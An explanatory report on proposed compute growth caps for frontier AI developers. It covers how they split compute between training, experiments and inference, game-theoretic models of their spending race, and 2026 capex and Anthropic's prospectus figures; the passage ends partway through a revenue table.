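# Compute growth caps and the AI developers' spending race

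## What the developers are buying and what a growth cap would limit

A compute growth cap is an enforced limit on how much an AI developer's computing power, or compute, may grow from one year to the next. It would constrain the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. These companies have been multiplying their compute year after year, and their spending has grown large enough to worry investors. Some investors and commentators think the companies spend this much mainly because their rivals do. On this view, limiting all of them at once would save each company money without making it fall behind the others.

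### Training, experiments and inference

Engineers measure compute in operations performed or hours of chip time. Developers use it for training, experiments, and inference. In training, a developer produces a model by passing a vast body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, then refining the result in further rounds of practice and scoring. Experiments come earlier and include running smaller trials, generating artificial training data, and building whole models that are never released to the public. Inference is running a finished model, usually to answer a paying customer.

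Public discussion of what a model costs usually refers to the final training run, which is a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a tenth of that on the final runs behind its released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their research spending before listing their shares. These figures cover only three companies, and they measure money rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big run does, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher. Even so, a rule that limited only the size of the final run would leave most research spending unrestricted.

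The split between research and inference varies more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after research took the larger share the year before. Anthropic leans further towards research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took an estimated two thirds or more. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split, which will matter to anyone who wants to limit only one use. Inference also brings in revenue immediately, whereas research does so only later, if the better model sells.

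### Who owns the machines

Some developers own data centres, some rent, and some do both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025 in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Almost all rented from cloud companies |
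| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent's own data centres |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Almost all rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly its parent's own, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own; it now rents some out |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that all five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date. A cap on frontier developers would not limit the rest, which runs advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else.

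Owners pay through capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. An owner pays early, spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, and can cut next year's order if prospects worsen. It cannot get back what it has already spent, though it can let other companies use the machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders in May 2026 that the company could sell capacity if it ever felt it had overbuilt. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the combined planned 2026 capex of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion.

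Renters sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity over several years. Such a contract puts no data centre on the renter's books, but it can be harder to get out of than a building programme. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the machines. Similarly, if Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports, from a draft prospectus, that about 80% of the planned spending was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The agreement with SpaceXAI is looser, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

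One company's commitment to buy computing power is often the reason for another's capital spending. Amazon and Google build capacity partly because Anthropic has promised to pay for it, and both also own shares in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Any money a cap saved Anthropic could therefore be lost revenue for Google. If the cap took effect mid-contract, Anthropic might save nothing for years unless it could use the surplus machines for something the cap didn't restrict or pass them on to someone else.

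### Cap, ceiling and pause

A growth cap limits the compute a developer uses each year to at most k times what it used the year before, where k is the permitted yearly factor. An absolute ceiling sets the same maximum for every year. A temporary pause forbids some activity until a set date or until a condition is met.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. A growth cap with k at 1.58 lets it have 158 units after one year, 251 after two and 398 after three. A fixed ceiling of 150 units binds within the first year. A pause on training lets the developer keep all 100 units and use them for anything except training. When the pause ends, it can immediately train with all the compute it has accumulated, unless another rule prevents it.

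Most current proposals are not growth caps. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, first proposes a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The pause could be enforced by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. The group's next option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for capabilities R&D, the experiments and training that make models more capable. The cut would be severe at first, but it would not cap growth, because if a company's total compute quadrupled, its compute for capabilities R&D would too. Semafor reports that the group also wants the United States and China to agree to pause frontier research. People often call all such measures "pacing", a word that the Institute for Progress'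 *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* rightly calls vague.

If every developer grew at the maximum rate, a growth cap would also keep the ratios between them fixed, whereas under a ceiling the smaller developers would eventually catch up. Starting from the December 2025 estimates, three years of growth by a factor of 1.58 a year would take OpenAI to about 6.9 million H100 equivalents and SpaceXAI to about 2.4 million. OpenAI would still have 2.8 times as much compute, and SpaceXAI could not reduce that ratio by spending more.

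### What one yearly rate amounts to

Researchers often state growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An early proposal for limiting training runs set the limit at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 10 to the power 0.2, or 1.58, which allows growth of 58% a year and a doubling every 18 months. Over three years the exponents add up to 0.6, which allows total growth by a factor of about 4.

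Actual growth has been far faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, still puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that rate, compute grows 125-fold in three years. A developer held to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would need about ten and a half years to achieve the same increase. Epoch AI gives a range of four to six times a year, which would put the three-year increase between 64-fold and 216-fold.

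The fivefold rate describes final training runs and is a poor guide to the other ways developers use their chips. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, even as the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developers have also disclosed little about how they trained their closed models since early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is based on little data. The best evidence on a company's total compute comes from OpenAI, whose total roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, it would grow 64-fold in three years, so a cap of 1.58 would still restrict growth severely.

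None of these rates is certain to last. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of roughly nine months around 2027. The leading developers' compute has also been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which can continue only until they hold most of that stock. If growth slows for these reasons anyway, a cap would reduce it by less than the gap between 4 and 125 suggests.

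Compute has grown faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it each year, and the financial case for a cap depends on this difference. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while training costs have grown about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, a developer whose compute was growing steadily at 58% a year would need to raise its yearly spending on chips by only about 6%.

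### The argument to be judged

Each developer buys compute this fast largely because the others do. One that slowed alone would risk losing customers, staff and its place among the leading developers. When all of them speed up together, each spends far more and their relative positions barely change. An enforced cap that held them all to the same slower rate would leave those positions roughly the same as without it, and each developer would spend less. The gain would be greatest if AI earned less than the developers hoped or if lenders and shareholders stopped financing the expansion. No developer can get this result alone, so all of them have reason to want a cap.

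People in finance have made the first half of this case in public. Tony Yoseloff, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner, called the spending "a little bit of a prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had held back. "You have to invest in it because your peers are investing in it," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *Big Tech's huge AI spend*. Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger’s dilemma*, likewise writes that a chief executive who waits for clearer returns while rivals build can fall behind on capacity, talent and customers. The investment firm Cornell Capital Group makes the fullest version of the argument, which 龙玥 summarises in *从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Heavy investment is rational whatever rivals do, the firm argues, because a company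 that invests heavily can dominate the market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back may not survive if they invest.

These accounts are mainly about the big technology companies and their capex. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute and appear in the accounts as customers, so they may not face the same payoffs. The premise that companies' relative positions barely change is also open to doubt. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI throughout 2025 but has been catching up, and SpaceXAI, which used to build only for itself, now rents a whole data centre to Anthropic. A company that is gaining on its rivals has less reason to want the ratios of compute between them frozen.

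A separate and better-known argument for slowing down concerns safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains in the same game-theoretic terms that AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. The benefit of slowing together is a lower chance of catastrophe, which would be worth having even if compute were free. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model almost exactly that case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while the level of capability that counts as safe rises at a fixed rate. Development has no direct cost, so slowing down saves the firms no money. When they are level with each other, they still both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above the safe level, but beyond that point they race. The financial argument, by contrast, depends on the cost of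 development and would hold even without a risk of catastrophe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides what drives a race into discounting (a prize is worth more if it comes sooner), a hazard that each firm's speed imposes on the others, and the contest for the prize itself. The financial argument rests on the contest, while the safety argument rests on both the contest and the hazard.

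One cap could serve both safety and financial motives, though not equally well. Someone worried about catastrophe wants to restrain research and can leave inference alone, as the AI Futures Project does so that companies keep their revenue. The group also objects to holding research to a constant share of compute, because most of the delay would come early, while models are still relatively weak, and it wants the delay later. A finance director would want the cap before the next large contract, however capable models are by then, and would cut a costly data centre that poses no danger as readily as any other.

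### What has to be settled

Anyone judging the financial argument has to answer these questions:

1. Do the developers' payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, or would some of them gladly hold back if they were sure that the others would?
2. What do they spend, what does the spending earn, and how do the payoffs change if returns disappoint or credit dries up?
3. Which compute should a cap limit, and how much would it save once existing contracts and cheaper chips come into the reckoning?
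4. Do the developers themselves say that they spend because of their rivals?
5. When one of them did hold back, did it lose ground?
6. What would stop a developer from cheating on a shared limit, or an outsider from overtaking everyone bound by it?
7. Under what conditions would developers gain from a cap, and would they then support one?

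## Write the race down as a game and test whether it is a prisoner's dilemma

Two games could produce the spending race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by competing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to hold back if it is sure the others will, and to compete otherwise. Seeing every developer spend heavily is not enough to tell which game they are playing.

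If the developers promise each other to slow down, the type of game determines whether the promise needs enforcement. In an assurance game, a developer that believes the promise has no reason to break it, so reliable information about rivals' compute might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by cheating even when it is certain that everyone else will keep their word, so there must be a penalty for breaking the promise. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for everyone to compete. The assurance game also has a better equilibrium, in which everyone slows down, but players can still get stuck competing.

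### Four labs and a fixed prize

Suppose four identical labs compete for $1,600 billion in total sales. Each spends either $150 billion or $300 billion on compute, and its share of the sales equals its share of the spending. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any actual company.

If all four labs spend $300 billion, each collects $400 billion, a quarter of the sales, and keeps $100 billion. If all four spend $150 billion, each still collects $400 billion and keeps $250 billion. In the other cases, a lab's earnings depend on how many of its three rivals spend $300 billion.

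| Rivals that spend $300 billion | Profit from spending $300 billion | Profit from spending $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $340 billion | $250 billion |
| One | $233 billion | $170 billion |
| Two | $157 billion | $117 billion |
| All three | $100 billion | $79 billion |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because high spending earns a lab more in every row, yet all four labs would be better off if none of them did it. If one lab spends more while the others hold back, its share rises from 25% to 40%, which brings in another $240 billion of sales for another $150 billion of compute. Its three rivals lose $80 billion each. Together, the four labs are poorer by the $150 billion spent on extra compute, because it created no new sales.

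The result depends on the size of the prize. With the same two spending levels, the prize must be above $1,400 billion for high spending to be a lab's best choice whatever its rivals do. If the prize is below $1,000 billion, low spending is the best choice whatever its rivals do, and the labs hold back without any agreement. Between those two values, a lab does best to spend high if its rivals spend low, and low if they all spend high, a pattern game theorists call chicken. At a prize of $1,200 billion, for example, a lab facing three high spenders earns $21 billion by spending low and nothing by spending high.

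Actual developers can choose any amount, so it helps to know where spending would settle. Let V be the prize, n the number of labs, x what one lab spends and S what its rivals spend together. The lab's profit is

V × x / (x + S) − x.

One more dollar of spending raises its sales by V × S / (x + S)². The lab stops when that figure has fallen to exactly one dollar. Because the labs are identical, S equals (n − 1)x and total spending equals nx. Putting these in gives V(n − 1)x / (n²x²) = 1, and therefore

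x = V(n − 1) / n².

With four labs and a prize of $1,600 billion, x is $300 billion, so the higher spending level in the example is the one the labs would reach if they chose freely. Each lab keeps V/n², or $100 billion. Together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is half with two labs, three quarters with four and four fifths with five. A lab with no rivals would spend almost nothing, since it would win the prize anyway.

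If the labs foresee a smaller prize, they adjust to it without a cap. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out that in this kind of contest, the share of the prize spent on competing does not depend on the prize's size. By the formula, if V halves, each lab's spending and profit both halve, and the labs still waste three quarters of the prize. They run into trouble when they have already signed contracts in expectation of a larger prize than they get.

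A developer that expands quickly may also have to pay more for each further unit of compute, because it must outbid others for chips and electricity. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the share of the prize that competitors spend as (1/γ) × (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of competitors and γ measures how steeply costs climb, with γ equal to 1 when the cost per unit stays constant. Four labs together spend three quarters of the prize when γ is 1, but three eighths when γ is 2. Scarce compute therefore already limits spending to some extent, so a cap would save less.

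### When more compute enlarges the market

The assumption of a fixed prize is the most favourable to a cap, and probably the least realistic. More compute allows better models and more customers, so some of the sales would be new rather than taken from rivals. Suppose instead that total revenue is 40√X, where X is the four labs' total spending on compute, both in billions of dollars. Doubling that spending then raises revenue by about 41%. The labs still divide the revenue in proportion to what they spend.

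A lab spending x now receives 40x/√X, so spending another dollar brings it 40/√X − 20x/X^1.5. With four equal labs, x is X/4 and that extra revenue is 35/√X. Each lab spends until another dollar brings in only one dollar, which happens when X is 1,225. Racing labs therefore spend a total of $1,225 billion and take in $1,400 billion, leaving a joint profit of $175 billion.

If the labs acted together, they would stop spending more when another dollar from the group brought in one dollar of total revenue. That happens at X = 400, where revenue is $800 billion and joint profit is $400 billion. The labs are still in a prisoner's dilemma, because if all of them held to this level, any one lab could raise its own profit by about 75 cents by spending another dollar.

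The gain from a cap is much smaller than under a fixed prize, though. Cutting spending from 1,225 to 400 saves $825 billion but loses $600 billion of revenue, so the labs keep only $225 billion. At X = 25, joint profit is back to $175 billion, and any lower cap leaves the labs worse off than racing. Much of the width of the range between 25 and 1,225 comes from the square root, under which the first few billions of compute bring in a lot of revenue. If a useful model needed some minimum spending, caps would start to hurt the labs at a much higher level.

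*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes a similar comparison without the algebra. It asks how fast someone would build if they were certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet and they controlled the only AI company in the world. The answer is "You would take your time." A sole company would wait for revenue, see how its cooling systems performed, change its designs and put new power stations where they were most useful. In the example with the growing market, that company would choose 400, while four competing labs end up at 1,225.

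The essay then argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google do not have this option. When one of them builds more, the others have a reason to follow, and because land, power and labour are scarce, a company that waits may find them already taken. Overbuilding can also be a form of defence, since only companies able to survive large write-offs can stay in the race. If buying early also stops a rival from buying, a lab has a further reason to spend, unrelated to its own customers, which the contest formula leaves out.

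The essay is an investor's opinion, and it offers a thought experiment instead of evidence. Sequoia also has a stake, because it backs start-ups, and the essay describes the overbuilding as effectively a subsidy for them. Still, the essay's distinction between how much to build and how fast is useful here, because a growth cap would limit only the speed. Someone can expect enormous demand for AI and still think that the developers are building too quickly.

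*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a race in which the winner takes most of the revenue, and argues that firms commit too much capital relative to the social returns. Social returns include what customers gain from cheap and plentiful AI. A cap chosen to maximise the labs' joint profit ignores those gains, so it could leave society as a whole worse off even if the labs earn more.

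Without rivalry, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab's revenue is 20√x, which depends only on its own compute, x. Each lab then chooses x = 100 and makes a profit of $100 billion whatever the others do. The total is again 400, but this time the labs reach it without an agreement. A cap above 100 per lab has no effect, and any cap below 100 lowers profits. A cap of 50, for example, cuts each lab's profit to about $91 billion.

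Developers' real markets presumably lie between these cases. Two labs that sell coding assistants to the same companies compete for a nearly fixed prize, while a lab that finds a new use for its models takes little business from other labs.

### Unequal labs, and a prize for the first to arrive

The developers differ in size and in what they pay for compute. Suppose the prize is again $1,600 billion, but one lab pays 70 cents for compute that costs the other three a dollar, perhaps because it designs its own chips. That lab spends about $393 billion and nets $299 billion, while each of the others spends about $245 billion and nets $57 billion.

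A rule that halves every lab's compute leaves market shares unchanged and cuts each lab's compute costs in half. The cheap lab's profit rises to about $496 billion and each of the others' to $180 billion, so all four gain. If the rule instead sets the same ceiling for every lab, at an amount of compute that costs the three ordinary labs $150 billion each, all four have a quarter of the market. The ordinary labs then earn $250 billion each, but the cheap lab earns $295 billion, slightly less than it earned by racing. It would oppose the ceiling unless the others agreed to set it a little lower.

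A growth cap resembles the proportional rule because it fixes the ratios between developers. That suits a leader, but a lab that expects to catch up can earn more in an open race. Suppose a small lab has 8% of the four labs' compute today but would draw level in an open race and earn $100 billion. A cap that froze the shares and held total spending at $600 billion would leave $1,000 billion of profit to divide, and the small lab would get $80 billion of it. The lab would therefore rather race, and would prefer the cap only if its frozen share were above 10%.

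Restraining the leader does not necessarily help the smallest lab either. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) cites a contest with three players, each uncertain about the others, in which handicapping the strongest player can harm the weakest.

The four-lab example assumes that twice the compute brings twice the sales. Some people expect a sharper contest, in which the first company to build a sufficiently capable system takes nearly everything. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula that covers a range of cases. With n contestants and a prize V, each keeps V × (1/n − τ(n − 1)/n²), where τ measures how decisive a lead in spending is. In the example, τ is 1. If τ were ½, each lab would choose to spend $150 billion, the lower level in the example, without a cap. At 4/3 or above, the four labs together spend the whole prize and expect to keep nothing.

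Labs that expect to keep nothing have the most to gain from a cap. If an equal limit of $150 billion left the outcome to luck, each lab would have a one in four chance of winning $1,600 billion and an expected profit of $250 billion. But cheating would also be more profitable than ever, because a lab that secretly spent slightly more than the others could collect the entire prize. A cap that froze unequal shares would be worse for the smaller labs than an equal one, because the leader would almost certainly arrive first. Only the leader would have reason to sign such a cap, unless it also divided the prize among the labs.

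Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. The author did not measure the 2.5 but chose it so that three racing labs would put half of their compute into research, a share he had also assumed.

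Leaving the cost of compute out of the payoffs tends to exaggerate how hard labs race when there are many of them. In the same paper's calculations, which leave it out, two labs devote 11% of their compute to research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most that the model allows. In the contest where labs pay for the compute they use, adding a fourth lab raises total spending but lowers each lab's own from about $356 billion to $300 billion, because each is competing for a smaller share.

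Developers may also spend less in a long race than in a single decisive one. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that contestants who fight over several rounds always spend less in total than the prize is worth, partly because those who fall behind have less reason to keep trying, which is called a discouragement effect. People don't always behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants who were behind chose the fast, unsafe option more often, and everyone's choices depended on what their opponent had done before. The game tested appetite for risk and participants didn't have to pay for compute, so it is weak evidence about spending, but it is a reason not to assume that a trailing developer will give up.

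### When racing harms everyone at once

None of the examples so far is an assurance game. To produce one, a harm must fall on all the labs as soon as any of them races. Suppose the first lab to spend high costs every lab, including itself, $100 billion, perhaps by frightening the lenders they all depend on. A lab that spends high alone now earns $240 billion, less than the $250 billion it earns if all the labs hold back. If a rival has already spent high, the harm has already occurred, and a lab earns more by joining in ($133 billion) than by holding back ($70 billion). Any shared harm above $90 billion turns this dilemma into an assurance game.

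Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, built a model around a harm of this kind in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can stand in for people on most economic and military tasks. The model has two identical countries, with the United States and China in mind. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. One country reaches AGI first and receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B.

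If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

A country that accelerates against a slower rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is best whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which the paper calls a coordination game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. Two countries at the baseline pace expect 60 each. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, so it will accelerate. If c is 25, it expects only 51 and would rather wait if its rival waits too. If the rival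 accelerates, both countries lose c either way, so the best reply is always to accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Holding back is easier to sustain if it brings better returns before AGI arrives, and if that is likely to take a long time. This part of the model is the closest to the financial argument, since money saved on compute every year would count as such a return. The model doesn't otherwise include a price for compute. Its players are governments that direct their companies, and a version with private firms is among the extensions the paper suggests others might attempt.

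Suppose that accelerating in their game also carries a private cost s, whatever the other player does. If the gain from accelerating is below s, nobody races. If it is between s and s + c, the game is an assurance game, and if it is above s + c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With no shared harm, c is zero and the middle range vanishes. In this simple setting, the cost of compute alone produces either a prisoner's dilemma or no race, so developers who would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same must be worried about a shared harm.

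*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar division with a richer model, in which a firm's own progress raises its profit by more than a rival's progress lowers it. Two firms that advance together therefore both earn more, as in a growing market. If the firms start level at the edge of safety and the risk of disaster is low, both prefer racing to keeping to the safe pace, so there is no dilemma. At intermediate risk, both prefer the safe pace, but racing and restraint are each an equilibrium, which makes it an assurance game. At high risk, racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival kept racing.

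More competitors can make the outcome worse even for the winner. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical number of firms above which all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Their result depends on existential risk, so it does not show that competition alone will drive developers into losses. In the spending contest with identical labs, every lab still expects a profit as long as a lead is not too decisive.

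### Why dearer compute is not the same as a cap

A government could try to slow the race by making compute more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute at a price and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and its spending on safety lowers the risk of a disaster that would cancel the prize and hurt everyone. The equations have no neat solution, so the paper searches for equilibria by computer, letting each lab respond to the others until none wants to change. It then checks each claim over a range of parameter values, so its findings are regularities rather than theorems.

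With identical labs, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ > α/β, where α measures how well safety improves with compute, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. This condition arises because more expensive compute reduces work on both safety and performance. If α and β are both 0.5, shrinking all compute by the same proportion improves safety when θ is above 1 and reduces it when θ is below 1. The same arithmetic applies to a cap on total compute, so someone who wants a cap for the sake of safety has reason to exempt safety research.

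If we leave safety out of the model and let performance grow as compute to the power β, solving the contest as before shows that each lab spends βV(n − 1)/n² on compute. This amount does not depend on the price of compute. If the price doubles, the labs buy half as much and spend the same amount of money. A tax on compute would therefore slow the labs down without saving them money, whereas a limit on quantity would let them keep what they would have spent on compute above the limit. Cheaper chips would not end an arms race over a fixed prize, because the labs would buy more of them.

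Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens if one lab gets its compute more cheaply than the rest. A big enough discount makes the outcome as safe as one likes, because the favoured lab can be careful without fearing its rivals. But a small discount can do harm if safety falls sharply as performance rises, because helping the weaker lab brings the two closer together and both then take less care. These results assume the value of winning is fixed. The authors warn that the result about a large discount would not strictly hold if labs valued better AI for its own sake.

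### How to tell which game the developers are in

Many commentators infer a prisoner's dilemma directly from the fear of falling behind. Goswami (2026) argues in *The AI Investment Cycle*, a Takshashila Institution paper, that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, because overinvesting only loses it money while falling behind threatens its survival. That may be true of Microsoft or Google, but it is less true of a developer that rents its compute, which may go bankrupt paying for machines it can't use. Heavy spending can also be dominant when falling behind isn't fatal. In the four-lab example, a lab that holds back while the other three spend heavily still makes $79 billion.

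High spending is weak evidence too. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, with forecasts of about double that for 2026. They reason that firms would take on this much bankruptcy risk only if they expected profits to grow to match, and they infer a coming boom in productivity. But the contest formula also predicts high spending if the prize is large, so the total alone cannot show whether the firms are spending because of rivalry or because they expect higher profits.

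Profitability does not show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma either. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) proposes that investors ask whether spending on AI creates additional cash flow or merely preserves a company's position. Its simplified payback condition is that yearly AI revenue should cover the capital outlay spread over the equipment's life, plus running costs and the cost of capital. This is a sensible check on one company, but four labs that each spend $300 billion to earn $400 billion could all pass it while together wasting $600 billion. Finding a dilemma requires comparing what a dollar of compute earns for the developer that spends it with what it earns for all the developers combined. In the growing market above, the last dollar a racing lab spends brings it one dollar of revenue but adds only 57 cents to the four labs' combined revenue, because the other 43 cents come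 from its rivals.

| Fact to establish | Evidence for a prisoner's dilemma | Evidence against one |
|---|---|---|
| Where a developer's extra revenue comes from when it adds compute | Largely from customers who leave its rivals | New customers and new uses, with rivals' sales hardly affected |
| What the latest dollar of compute earns | About a dollar for the developer, much less for the industry | About a dollar for both |
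| What a developer would do if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down | Keep expanding to take their customers | Slow down as well, which would indicate an assurance game |
| How the smaller developers expect to fare if a cap freezes their shares | Better than in the race, because their costs fall | Worse, because they were catching up or hoped to arrive first |

Evidence for the first two rows has to come from the developers' accounts. A shortage of compute makes those accounts harder to interpret, because a company that is turning customers away can earn more from new machines without taking business from a rival.

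## Check the accounts: what developers spend, what it earns, and what changes if returns or credit weaken

Quarterly results from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta show what they spend on data centres and how much cash they have left. Developers that rent their compute were harder to examine until Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, ahead of its Nasdaq listing in November. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list. Outsiders cannot yet check forecasts of OpenAI's spending and losses by 2030 against its accounts, so Anthropic has to be the main example of a developer that rents.

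### What the largest companies spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over $210 billion of capital expenditure (capex) by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, was negative at three of them. The quarterly figures for Microsoft come from the Israeli news site Ynet (2026).

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
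|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion for the year, and by October the total had risen to $720–740 billion. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre owners could spend up to $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than their own cash would cover.

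A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Alphabet made a net profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter because its accounts spread the price of a server over about six years. A European fine and a stock of chips for sale also reduced its cash flow. Still, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. They now rely on investors for part of the money they spend. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Together with Oracle, the four also sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24.

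In the third quarter, Meta's capex rose slightly above its cash from operations, which was $32.8 billion (Meta 2026). To reach its planned capex for the year, Meta has to spend $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter. If operations brought in only $32.8 billion again, the shortfall would grow to $16–26 billion. It will probably be smaller, since Meta expects revenue to rise from $64.6 billion to $73–76 billion. The company also holds $82.5 billion in cash and securities.

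Zuckerberg said in May that Meta could sell capacity if it overbuilt, but the company has no obvious surplus yet. Its new AI app, Muse, takes a great deal of compute to run. However, Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If usage stayed the same, a tenfold improvement would free nine tenths of the machines that run it.

SpaceXAI, by contrast, already rents computing capacity to Anthropic. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data centres, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. SpaceXAI could evidently do without those machines, but a rival wanted them immediately, so the industry as a whole didn't have too many.

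### What Anthropic's compute earns

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and lost more than $8 billion on its operations, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost it $7.33 billion, about three times as much as in 2024. Revenue then grew much faster than compute costs.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
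|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion | About $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion | −$0.6 billion | About $1.70 |

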